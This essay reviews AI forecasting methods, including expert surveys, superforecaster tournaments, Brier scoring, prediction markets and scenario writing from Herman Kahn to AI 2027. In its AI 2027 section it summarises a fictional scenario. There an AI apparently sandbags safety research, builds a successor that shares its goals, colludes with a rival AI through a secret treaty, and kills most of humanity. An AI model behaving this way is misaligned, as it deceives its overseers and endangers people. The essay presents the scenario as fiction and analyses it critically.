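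*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or at leading conferences. The paper came out in October 2025, but the researchers answered in autumn 2023.

The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The survey also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2116.

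These answers are hard to reconcile because the forecasts put full automation 69 years after high-level machine intelligence. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report whose text was drafted mostly by language models, attributes the gap to the time the economy needs to deploy the technology. But the instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. A more likely explanation is that respondents thought of surgeons and judges when they read "occupation" and of something smaller when they read "task". Gordon and Helmer's forecast for personality-control drugs had moved by almost as many years between rounds.

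The survey also asked for dates in two ways. Some researchers gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and others gave probabilities for fixed dates. Sarma and colleagues estimated that such framing shifts answers by ten to fifteen years within a single definition. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve crosses 50% in 2047, which may differ from the median of the researchers' own answers.

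A survey like this drops Delphi's rounds, so respondents never see one another's answers or reasons and never reconsider their own. This protects them from what Sackman called group suggestion and makes it practical to collect thousands of answers. But the organisers have no second round in which to discover, as Gordon and Helmer did, that people understood the question differently.

### From nuclear war to forecasting tournaments

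In 1984 the psychologist Philip Tetlock joined a National Research Council committee on how the social sciences could help prevent nuclear war. Specialists disagreed about how the Soviet leadership would respond to Ronald Reagan. Hardly any of them expected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, yet afterwards both hawks and doves could explain why the reforms fitted their views. To find out how often experts were right, Tetlock began asking them for explicit probabilities that he could check later. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, covers 284 experts and more than 82,000 forecasts. On average the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules.

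In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year tournament in which teams of researchers competed to forecast world events. Jason Matheny, later RAND's president, managed the programme. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers, trained some of them in probability, and gave more weight to forecasts from those with better records. They called the most accurate 2% each year "superforecasters". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that these people stayed accurate over several years, whereas most would have slipped back towards the average if they had just been lucky.

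Each step from Tetlock's tournament to current AI forecasting is documented. He helped found the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the two AI projects described below, and co-wrote the panel paper. Many of the institute's superforecasters qualified in the IARPA tournament. The link from RAND to Tetlock is much less certain. Both studied nuclear war and combined individual judgments, but this similarity does not show that he got the idea from Delphi. He also made two important changes by letting anyone qualify through accuracy, whatever their profession, and by scoring every forecast.

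### The persuasion tournament and the Brier score

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 subject experts. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, and could revise their answers through four stages. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive written arguments. The tournament kept Delphi's rounds and its exchange of reasons, but participants argued with each other directly instead of through an organiser's summaries.

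Delphi panels usually converged, but here the two groups stayed far apart. At the end, the median expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%.

Nobody can score those answers yet, but the tournament also included short-term questions. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

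(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecaster's probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

The score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event is 70% likely. If she states a probability of *p*, her expected score is 0.7 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.3 × *p*². This is lowest, at 0.21, when she says 70%, and rises to 0.30 if she says 100%.

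Over many questions, a low score requires both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster who gives every event the same average probability can be well calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for telling which events are more likely. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) instructed a language model to pursue both aims when forecasting.

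The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tabulates the probabilities that each group assigned to the results AI systems achieved on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The table presents each group's figure as if it came from one forecaster.

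| Test | Experts' probability | Experts' score | Superforecasters' probability | Superforecasters' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Average | | 0.50 | | 0.77 |

For the first test, the experts' score is (0.214 − 1)² = 0.62. Both groups would have done better on all three tests by forecasting 50%, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts.

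The three tests provide less evidence than they seem to. All of them measure language models, so one mistaken belief about how fast these models would improve could have skewed every answer, like the shared error in RAND's bomb experiment. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which also covered topics such as climate change and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

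### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks the same people new questions every month for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. About 60 superforecasters and 1,000 members of the public also answer. The organisers supply background figures, explain how they will settle each question, and tie pay to accuracy. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey.

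Like Delphi, the panel selects experts and collects their written reasons, but it doesn't have them revise their forecasts in quick rounds. Members can compare their forecasts with other people's after the results come out, and the organisers plan to start repeating old questions in the second year. Members therefore face less pressure to agree, but they are also less likely to have their minds changed by a good argument.

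The panel also measures how unsure each expert is, which a Delphi's interquartile range does not show. Murphy and colleagues often ask for a range as well as a best guess, which lets them split the total variation:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central estimates

Suppose one expert's forecast centres on 2035 and another's on 2055, each with a standard deviation of ten years. The variance within each forecast is 100 and the variance between them is also 100, for a total of 200. An organiser who collected only the experts' best guesses would miss the variance within each forecast, which is half the total. The panel's real forecasts split similarly, with 49% of the variation within experts and 51% between them.

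The newest figures on AGI come from a survey conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

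The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance is therefore about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so the date with an even chance falls in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they multiply medians from two separate answers. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. Grace's survey has the same year, but this is a coincidence, since the definitions differ and Grace's figure has no such condition.

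Panellists were forecasting what the panel itself will think, because there is no agreed test for AGI. This means the question can be settled, but the answer will depend on who is on the panel. It can also confuse readers. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording after people objected to how *Introducing LEAP* reported another question of this kind, about "rapid" AI progress.

Because the panel keeps the same members, it can show whether they have changed their minds. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

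Recruitment is the panel's main weakness. By late 2025, about 7% of the people on Murphy and colleagues' full list in the four fields (280 of 4,013) had completed a survey. Weighting the answers to match the intended population did not change the main results, but weighting cannot correct for characteristics the organisers did not measure, such as a strong prior interest in AI.

### Metaculus and prediction markets

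On Metaculus, anyone can post a probability and change it at any time. Forecasters can see the community's combined prediction and read comments from people who disagree. The process resembles a continuous Delphi survey, but without selected experts or private first answers. The site gives points for accuracy, and much of the reward is a public record of good forecasts. People who see the group's prediction before making their own may copy it, which makes their forecasts less informative than the same number of independent ones.

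Metaculus forecasts for AGI are much earlier than the expert panel's. Sarma and colleagues report that over several years the forecasts moved from about fifty years away to about five years away as of 2025. Definitions account for some of the difference, since Metaculus settles these questions by specific tests of ability, while the panel votes on performance across whole occupations. Self-selection may account for more, because people who choose to forecast AI in their spare time are not a random sample of any population.

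In a prediction market, traders bet money on whether events will happen. A contract might pay $1 if an event happens by a certain date, so a price of 38 cents implies a probability of about 38%. Traders who think the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, and they don't have to explain their reasoning. This works less well for distant events, because a trader who is sure of a forecast for 2050 has to tie up money for decades before the contract pays out.

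### How forecasts of AI have turned out

Early AI forecasts have a poor record. In 1962, I. J. Good guessed that an intelligence explosion would happen in 1978. In 1970 he put the arrival of an ultraintelligent machine at 1994, give or take ten years. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts contradicted each other, and their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. The most common forecast was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the forecasts in one such collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit set of 1990s futurists, and the subjects of a single series of interviews. The 95 predictions may therefore represent far fewer independent opinions.

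Forecasters have done better when they could track a single measured quantity. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of chess programs in their 1995 textbook and extended the trend. They predicted that a computer would overtake the world champion in 1997, and one did. People tend to remember successes like this one, so the example does not show how often such extrapolations fail.

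Recent AI forecasts have been both too low and too high. The persuasion tournament's participants underestimated language models. For 2025, many forecasters expected AI systems to score about 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the best score ended the year at about 80%, a shortfall its writer found slightly puzzling.

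AI systems came close to the expert panel's forecast for 2026 much faster. In April and May, members estimated the longest software task that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed three weeks later, METR had measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was most of the increase the panel had expected over eight months.

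A forecasting track record takes time to build. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. Prieto (2023) reports in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that 69 had resolved by June 2023. Forecasts on the other 42, over a third of the total, could not yet be scored for accuracy.

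### The Riemann hypothesis and the fine print

One of the panel's questions shows how a precisely worded forecast can miss the event that people care about. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven mathematical problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP (2025) asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave 60% for 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. For 2030, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20%.

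On 20 November 2026, about fourteen months after the survey closed, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium problems. Rubinstein (2026) states in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. It runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct.

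The panel's question is still open, however. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. If AI assisted, five specialists would also have to agree that its contribution was original and important and probably could not have been produced without AI. Under Clay's rules, the solution must have been published in a qualifying outlet for at least two years and be generally accepted by mathematicians. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* records that on 23 November 2026 Clay still listed the Riemann hypothesis as "active".

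Even if Clay counted the online release as publication, the two years would not end until November 2028, so the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no". The answer for 2030 could be "yes" if Clay acts promptly. But the only Millennium Prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, came about seven years after the proof, and the same delay would put a prize for the Riemann hypothesis in 2033.

Mayland had read the rules and gave 2% for 2027. If the answer is "no", his Brier score will be 0.02² = 0.0004, which is almost perfect. Someone who correctly predicted a proof in 2026 but overlooked the two-year rule and gave 90% will score 0.81. Mayland answered the question as written, and he gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median. But his 2027 score will show how well he read Clay's rules and very little about his understanding of AI. For the same reason, the panel's 20% for 2030 does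 not show how likely its members thought a proof was.

On Metaculus, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) had a community forecast of 38% in November 2025, a year before Alpöge's proof. Another Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), required an AI system to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge's proof would probably not count, because he worked on it with Claude.

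### From next year to the next century

Many people hope that forecasters who do well on short questions can also be trusted on long ones, and there is some support for this. Superforecasters stayed accurate from year to year and on many subjects, so their skill is not just knowledge of one country or one election. Long forecasts also depend partly on short ones, so a person who badly misjudged the last three years of AI progress is less credible about the next thirty. Decision-makers also have to choose their advisers somehow, and a record of accuracy is a better reason to choose someone than fame.

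In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues published one of the few direct tests of long-range forecasting, using forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. As the forecast period lengthened, accuracy fell faster on subjects where expertise had given no short-run advantage. Experts can evidently forecast some subjects with skill decades ahead.

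One objection to relying on these forecasters for AI is that most of the IARPA questions they practised on closed within about a year, and forecasters often do well on such questions by expecting little change. That habit is risky in a field where change is speeding up, and it may be why the superforecasters did worse than the experts on the AI tests. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and found it difficult to learn much from them, because many were too vague to judge and the facts needed to check others were hard to find.

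Forecasts of one-time events are even harder to evaluate. If humanity survives to 2100, the expert who gave extinction 6% will score 0.0036 and the superforecaster who gave it 1% will score 0.0001. This difference is too small to show who understood the risk better. If humanity does not survive, no one will be left to score the forecasts. Distinguishing a 1% risk from a 6% risk by counting extinctions would require something like a hundred comparable worlds, with one extinction expected at the lower risk and six at the higher.

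The evidence supports giving good short-term forecasters more weight on questions about the next few years, especially if their record includes AI. Their probabilities of extinction are still opinions, however carefully the organisers collected them, so Sackman's objection to presenting opinion as prediction applies to them.

Accurate forecasts can also be of little use to decision-makers. According to *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023), the recent revival of forecasting began as an attempt to improve intelligence reports that fed directly into decisions, but AI questions have seldom been tied to a particular choice. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a forecast would change under different policies. To use the expected value formula given earlier, a decision-maker needs P(*o* | *a*), the probability of an outcome if they take a certain action, but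 most surveys, tournaments and markets supply only P(*o*).

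## Scenarios from Herman Kahn to AI 2027

Even a well-calibrated date for AGI doesn't explain how it would arrive or what anyone could do along the way. Scenario writers try to describe both through a story. Herman Kahn made the technique famous at RAND in the 1950s. Its best-known recent example is *AI 2027* (2025), in which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors describe machines overtaking people within three years. Critics of Kahn and Kokotajlo made similar complaints that vivid detail can take the place of evidence.

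### How Kahn built a scenario

Kahn, a physicist, joined RAND in 1947 and became known for lectures that lasted up to twelve hours. By the usual account, RAND's staff needed a name for their imagined crises, and the screenwriter Leo Rosten suggested "scenario," the film industry's term for a plot outline.

Kahn started his scenarios from the present and added events one at a time, each a plausible result of the ones before. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener wrote that a scenario should answer how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each of the people involved could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. The second question matters more to a planner, who can do little with a bare probability of war. If a riot in Berlin leads one side in the story to mobilise, and the other mistakes this for an attack, the planner can see a use for a telephone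 line between the two capitals.

Kahn gave further reasons for writing scenarios in *Thinking about the Unthinkable* (1962). Writing a scenario forces analysts to deal with details that they could avoid in an abstract discussion, and it gives them artificial case histories where they have no real ones. He did not regard scenarios as predictions.

### Nuclear war in detail

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn worked through a series of imagined wars, up to an eighth world war, and estimated how many people would die and how long recovery would take. One table, headed "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States", ranges from 2 million American dead and a one-year economic recovery to 160 million dead and a recovery that takes a century.

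Kahn argued that the outcomes of nuclear war were "distinguishable." If deterrence failed, shelters and stockpiles might make the difference between 20 million deaths and 80 million, and a government that thought every nuclear war would end the world would not prepare them. Kahn applied the same reasoning to contaminated food. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* describes his plan to label food by its radioactivity and give the most contaminated to the elderly, who would die of something else before they could develop cancer.

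Reviewing the book in *Scientific American*, James Newman called it "a moral tract on mass murder". Stanley Kubrick drew on Kahn for the title character of *Dr Strangelove*. The serious argument behind the insults was that Kahn's tables made nuclear war look like a very large accident that competent administrators could clear up, and that leaders who believed this might be more willing to risk war. Kahn replied by asking critics of his cold reasoning whether they would prefer "a warm, human error".

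Kahn was right that some wars would be much worse than others and that somebody should plan for the difference. But the recovery times he set out in a table were still guesses. In the early 1980s, scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests far from any target. Kahn had left this out of his detailed account of the food supply because nobody had thought of it, and more detail of the same kind would not have fixed the omission.

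### A future without surprises

Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute, where he applied the method to society as a whole. *The Year 2000* grew partly out of work for Daniel Bell's commission. In it, Kahn and Wiener listed long-running trends, such as the growth of scientific knowledge, industry, cities and the capacity for mass destruction. They extended these into a "surprise-free" projection, meaning one that contained nothing they would find surprising, and called the result the Standard World. They also described eight "canonical variations" on it, in which countries became more closely integrated, turned inward or fell into disarray.

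Kahn and Wiener did not think the baseline was likely, and pointed out that 33 years without a surprise would be very surprising. They used it as a fixed point for comparison, so that readers could see what each variation changed. The method's weakness is that the baseline depends on what the forecasters can find surprising, and their Standard World of 2000 still included the Soviet Union.

The book also listed 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century. In a 2002 assessment, Richard Albright divided the list into nine fields and found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications were correct, compared with about half or less in each of the other fields. Kahn and Wiener had expected home computers and pocket telephones, but also undersea colonies and artificial moons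 to light large areas at night.

Albright thought the computing forecasts did better because computing had followed a long, steady trend of falling cost and rising performance, which forecasters could extend. Most of the other fields had no such trend. His result applies to the list and not to the scenarios, since nobody can score eight alternative worlds the same way. It still suggests that the parts of a technological story that extend a steady trend deserve the most trust.

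### Shell's sets of futures

The oil company Shell began using scenarios in the late 1960s. Pierre Wack, a French planner who had studied Kahn's work, found the company's first attempts useless, because managers learned only that they did not know the oil price when they were given a high, a medium and a low one. He and his colleagues began to separate what was already settled from what was still open. Wack compared this to predicting floods on the Ganges, where heavy monsoon rain upstream is sure to cause a flood downstream within days. By 1972 he thought that a squeeze on oil supplies was nearly as certain, though its timing was not, and Shell's planners showed the directors scenarios in which the price jumped. In late 1973, exporting countries cut production and the price roughly quadrupled.

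Shell's planners attached no probabilities to their stories. A manager who sees "60%" beside one scenario will plan for that one and forget the others, and the planners wanted managers to test each decision against every story in the set. But such a set is very hard to score for accuracy, since whatever happens will look a little like one of the stories. Shell's success in 1973 is also weaker evidence for the method than its fame suggests, because the best-known account is Wack's own and nobody knows how well the company would have done without him.

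### The story of AI 2027

Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI, where he wrote internal reports about how a race to AGI might unfold. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In an AI scenario he wrote in 2021, he correctly predicted American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, but he also predicted much that did not happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by his co-author Scott Alexander, calls the new scenario the "promised sequel". Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean also co-wrote AI 2027.

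The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and repeated the process. AI 2027 also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people who read drafts.

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. The scenario measures the effect by how much faster the company improves its algorithms than it would with human researchers alone.

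| Date in the story | OpenBrain's AI | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is better than any human coder | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Most human researchers have nothing useful to add | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better than any human AI researcher | 50 times |

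The table puts numbers on a version of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. AI 2027 does assume that some things slow it down. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but research goes only four times faster because every experiment still needs computing power.

In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in February 2027, and the leading Chinese company is soon only two months behind OpenBrain. By September, OpenBrain's researchers suspect that Agent-4 has goals of its own. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do the work badly. In October, somebody leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives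 must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

The scenario splits here into two endings. In the one that AI 2027 presents as more likely, the committee carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor that shares its goals, and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December 2027. American and Chinese AI systems then negotiate a treaty that secretly serves both systems, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the committee slows down and OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI, which works, although the company never has time to be sure.

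In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the authors added the second ending because they wanted to show what success would require and worried that readers would take a single ending as a sign of great confidence. They also tried to write a version in which countries slowed down for much longer than a few months, but could not make the international politics believable. Kahn would have considered that failure a result, because an analyst who cannot write a plausible path to an outcome learns something about the outcome, or at least about the analyst's own assumptions.

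AI 2027 came with five supporting forecasts, on computing power, dates, the speed of later progress, AI goals and security. Lifland told AXRP that, roughly speaking, the authors made the forecasts of computing power and AI goals first and then wrote the story to fit. The forecasts of dates and later speed came late in the project, when moving the story by a year would have meant a great deal of rewriting, so they mainly explained the authors' reasoning.

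### Why detail makes a story less likely and more convincing

Adding an event to a story can never make the whole story more probable. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

and the last factor, the probability of B if A happens, is at most 1. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that AI will automate coding by the end of 2027. If it does, she gives a 50% chance that superintelligence follows within a year, and if that happens too, a 50% chance that its goals conflict with those of its makers. (The numbers are invented.) The probability of all three is

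0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075

or 7.5%. Now add that Chinese spies steal a model (40%, given everything so far) and that somebody leaks a memo to a newspaper (30%):

0.075 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.009

Adding the spies and the leak makes the story about eight times less likely, lowering its probability to just under 1%. Readers tend to remember these details.

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this effect on professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first because it includes the same suspension and adds an invasion. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14%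 for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion and a suspension. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

*AI 2027* had unusually good help in making its events easy to imagine. It credits Alexander, a popular blogger who rewrote the drafts, with "the fun parts of the story". Lifland told AXRP that the goals the scenario gives Agent-4 had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. He defended the detail by arguing that vague claims are more often true but less useful, because nobody can build on them or say exactly where they go wrong.

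The same arithmetic can also mislead sceptics. The chance that AI escapes human control is the total over every way it could happen, with or without spies and newspapers. Multiplying the probabilities of one story's details gives only the chance of that story, so a result below 1% doesn't show that the overall danger is that low.

Lifland raised another difficulty. Suppose that each month there is a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. An author who always writes down the likeliest outcome will leave it out every time. But the chance of at least one such event in two years is

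1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.52

so the story in which nothing extraordinary happens is probably wrong, even though the author made the best choice each month. Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free world had this problem too. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* should perhaps have contained more wild events, though critics would then have had more to ridicule.

### The critics and the authors' replies

Ali Farhadi, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told the *New York Times* that *AI 2027* did not seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. *AI 2027* has supporting forecasts and pages of notes, which is much more than most predictions about AI come with. But evidence about computing power and test scores mainly supports the first part of the story, and its authors acknowledged that their account up to the end of 2026 was much better grounded than the rest. Other critics disputed the equations behind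 the dates, or objected that the story makes a race with China look inevitable.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that new technologies change the world slowly because organisations have to restructure to use them. Sarma and colleagues cite the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. The slowness of adoption is a strong objection to the part of the racing ending set in 2028, when robots rapidly build more robots. It has less force against the events of 2027, most of which take place inside one company that uses the AI it builds.

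Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that OpenBrain's AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that people would have much better protection against engineered diseases and hacking well before 2030. Asked a similar question on AXRP, Lifland said the biological weapon was only one possible mechanism. He thinks that once people have let AI systems with hostile goals run everything, the result hardly depends on the method. That may be so, but the disagreement then shifts to whether all the important AI systems would be working against humans in the first place. The racing ending requires this, but the defenders Buterin describes would have AI systems of their own.

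### Changed dates and the record so far

The title of AI 2027 has caused a good deal of confusion, and a scenario with a year in its title is harder to revise than a forecast on Metaculus. When writing began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median date for AGI, but by publication his median had moved later and 2027 was only the single most likely year. Lifland's median for an AI better than any human coder was 2030.

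They kept revising their dates, in both directions. In July 2025 they changed their model, which delayed its median by 1.5 years. Sarma and colleagues report that by the end of 2025 Kokotajlo expected AGI around 2030. Newspapers covered the change, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the articles contained substantial errors. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

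In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the same three authors graded the original story and estimated that AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the speed it described. They calculated that at 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Stretching the whole story in the same way would move superintelligence from December 2027, 32 months after publication, to November 2028, about 43 months after publication.

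They judged that the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate, and that the next section, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. They had seen no sign of the Chinese government merging the country's AI research into one national effort, with its own zone beside a nuclear power station, as that section describes. They had also expected the leading American company to be secure against organised criminals by then, and thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey they had chosen to measure it, though they wondered whether they should have chosen a different survey.

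Events since August have matched the scenario only in part. In the story, OpenBrain's latest version of Agent-1 can double the speed of algorithmic progress by January 2027. METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. This is a different measure, but it also suggests faster progress. The fictional stock market rises 30% in 2026, whereas the real Nasdaq stood at 24,187 on 4 December (Xinhua, December 2026), only about 4% above its level at the start of the year.

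This is a good record for a detailed story, with some qualifications. The authors graded their own work, and the figure of 70% to 90% depends on which measures they include and how they combine them. The most important quantity, how much AI speeds up coding, is also the hardest to measure. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that AI made their coding four times faster, while a METR study found a gain of only 4% to 20%, which METR considered too low. Kokotajlo settled on a factor of two. The authors also now say their dates apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically possible. That makes the forecasts clearer, but if a government slows development, a missed date will no longer count against the forecasts.

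So far, the hits and misses of *AI 2027* resemble those Albright found in *The Year 2000*. Kahn and Wiener did well on computing but did not foresee the Soviet collapse, while *AI 2027* did well on coding but misjudged the Chinese government. These are only two cases, but both fit the idea that measured trends are easier to forecast than political decisions.

### Five scenarios instead of one

*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is closer to Shell's approach. It contains five scenarios, each with two endings, and gives no probabilities. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress speeds up or levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete.

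The Centre for Future Generations reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, including whether AI has automated AI research, whether a method exists for keeping very capable systems aligned with their developers' goals, and whether the United States and China are in an open race. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team threw out those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then sorted the rest into about ten groups.

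Two of its rules together removed 192 of the 512 combinations, leaving 320. One removed every world without automated AI research in which the problem of controlling AI was also unsolved, because weaker AI would make that problem less urgent. The other removed every world with a US–China race but no automated research. Each rule covers 128 combinations, and 64 fall under both. The second rule is questionable, since governments can start racing because they *expect* automation, well before anyone has achieved it.

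The team also excluded worlds in which powerful, freely available models cause no great harm, because it considered the harmful cases more useful to policymakers, not because it thought the harmless ones unlikely. This is a reasonable way to choose training material, but it means that the number of bleak endings reflects what the team thought worth preparing for and is very weak evidence of what will probably happen.

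Events have already contradicted one of the five scenarios. In "Plateau", developers run short of good training data, investors lose interest, and progress nearly stops by late 2026. In reality, AI continued to improve rapidly throughout 2026. But one failure out of five hardly damages the set, and "Plateau" has an ending in which a huge training run succeeds and progress resumes. A single story like *AI 2027* is easier to prove wrong, which was intentional. *AI 2027* offered prizes for rival scenarios and said that concrete predictions would make it possible "to evaluate years later who was right".

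### RAND's advice in 2026

In their review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and predictions of particular years as weak ones. They say planners should use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, rather than optimise around a date. American defence officials already plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The review also recommends choosing in advance which events should trigger a change of plan, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or doing more than half of all AI research.

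This is sensible, but a government still has to divide a limited budget among the scenarios, which implies a view of how likely and how serious each one is. The review concedes that pointing to possible catastrophes can justify almost any amount of precaution. It also calls the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence", yet warns that many of its proposals would come too late if the shortest forecasts were right. The difference would matter to an agency that needs three years to hire and train its staff.

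### Kahn's influence on AI scenarios

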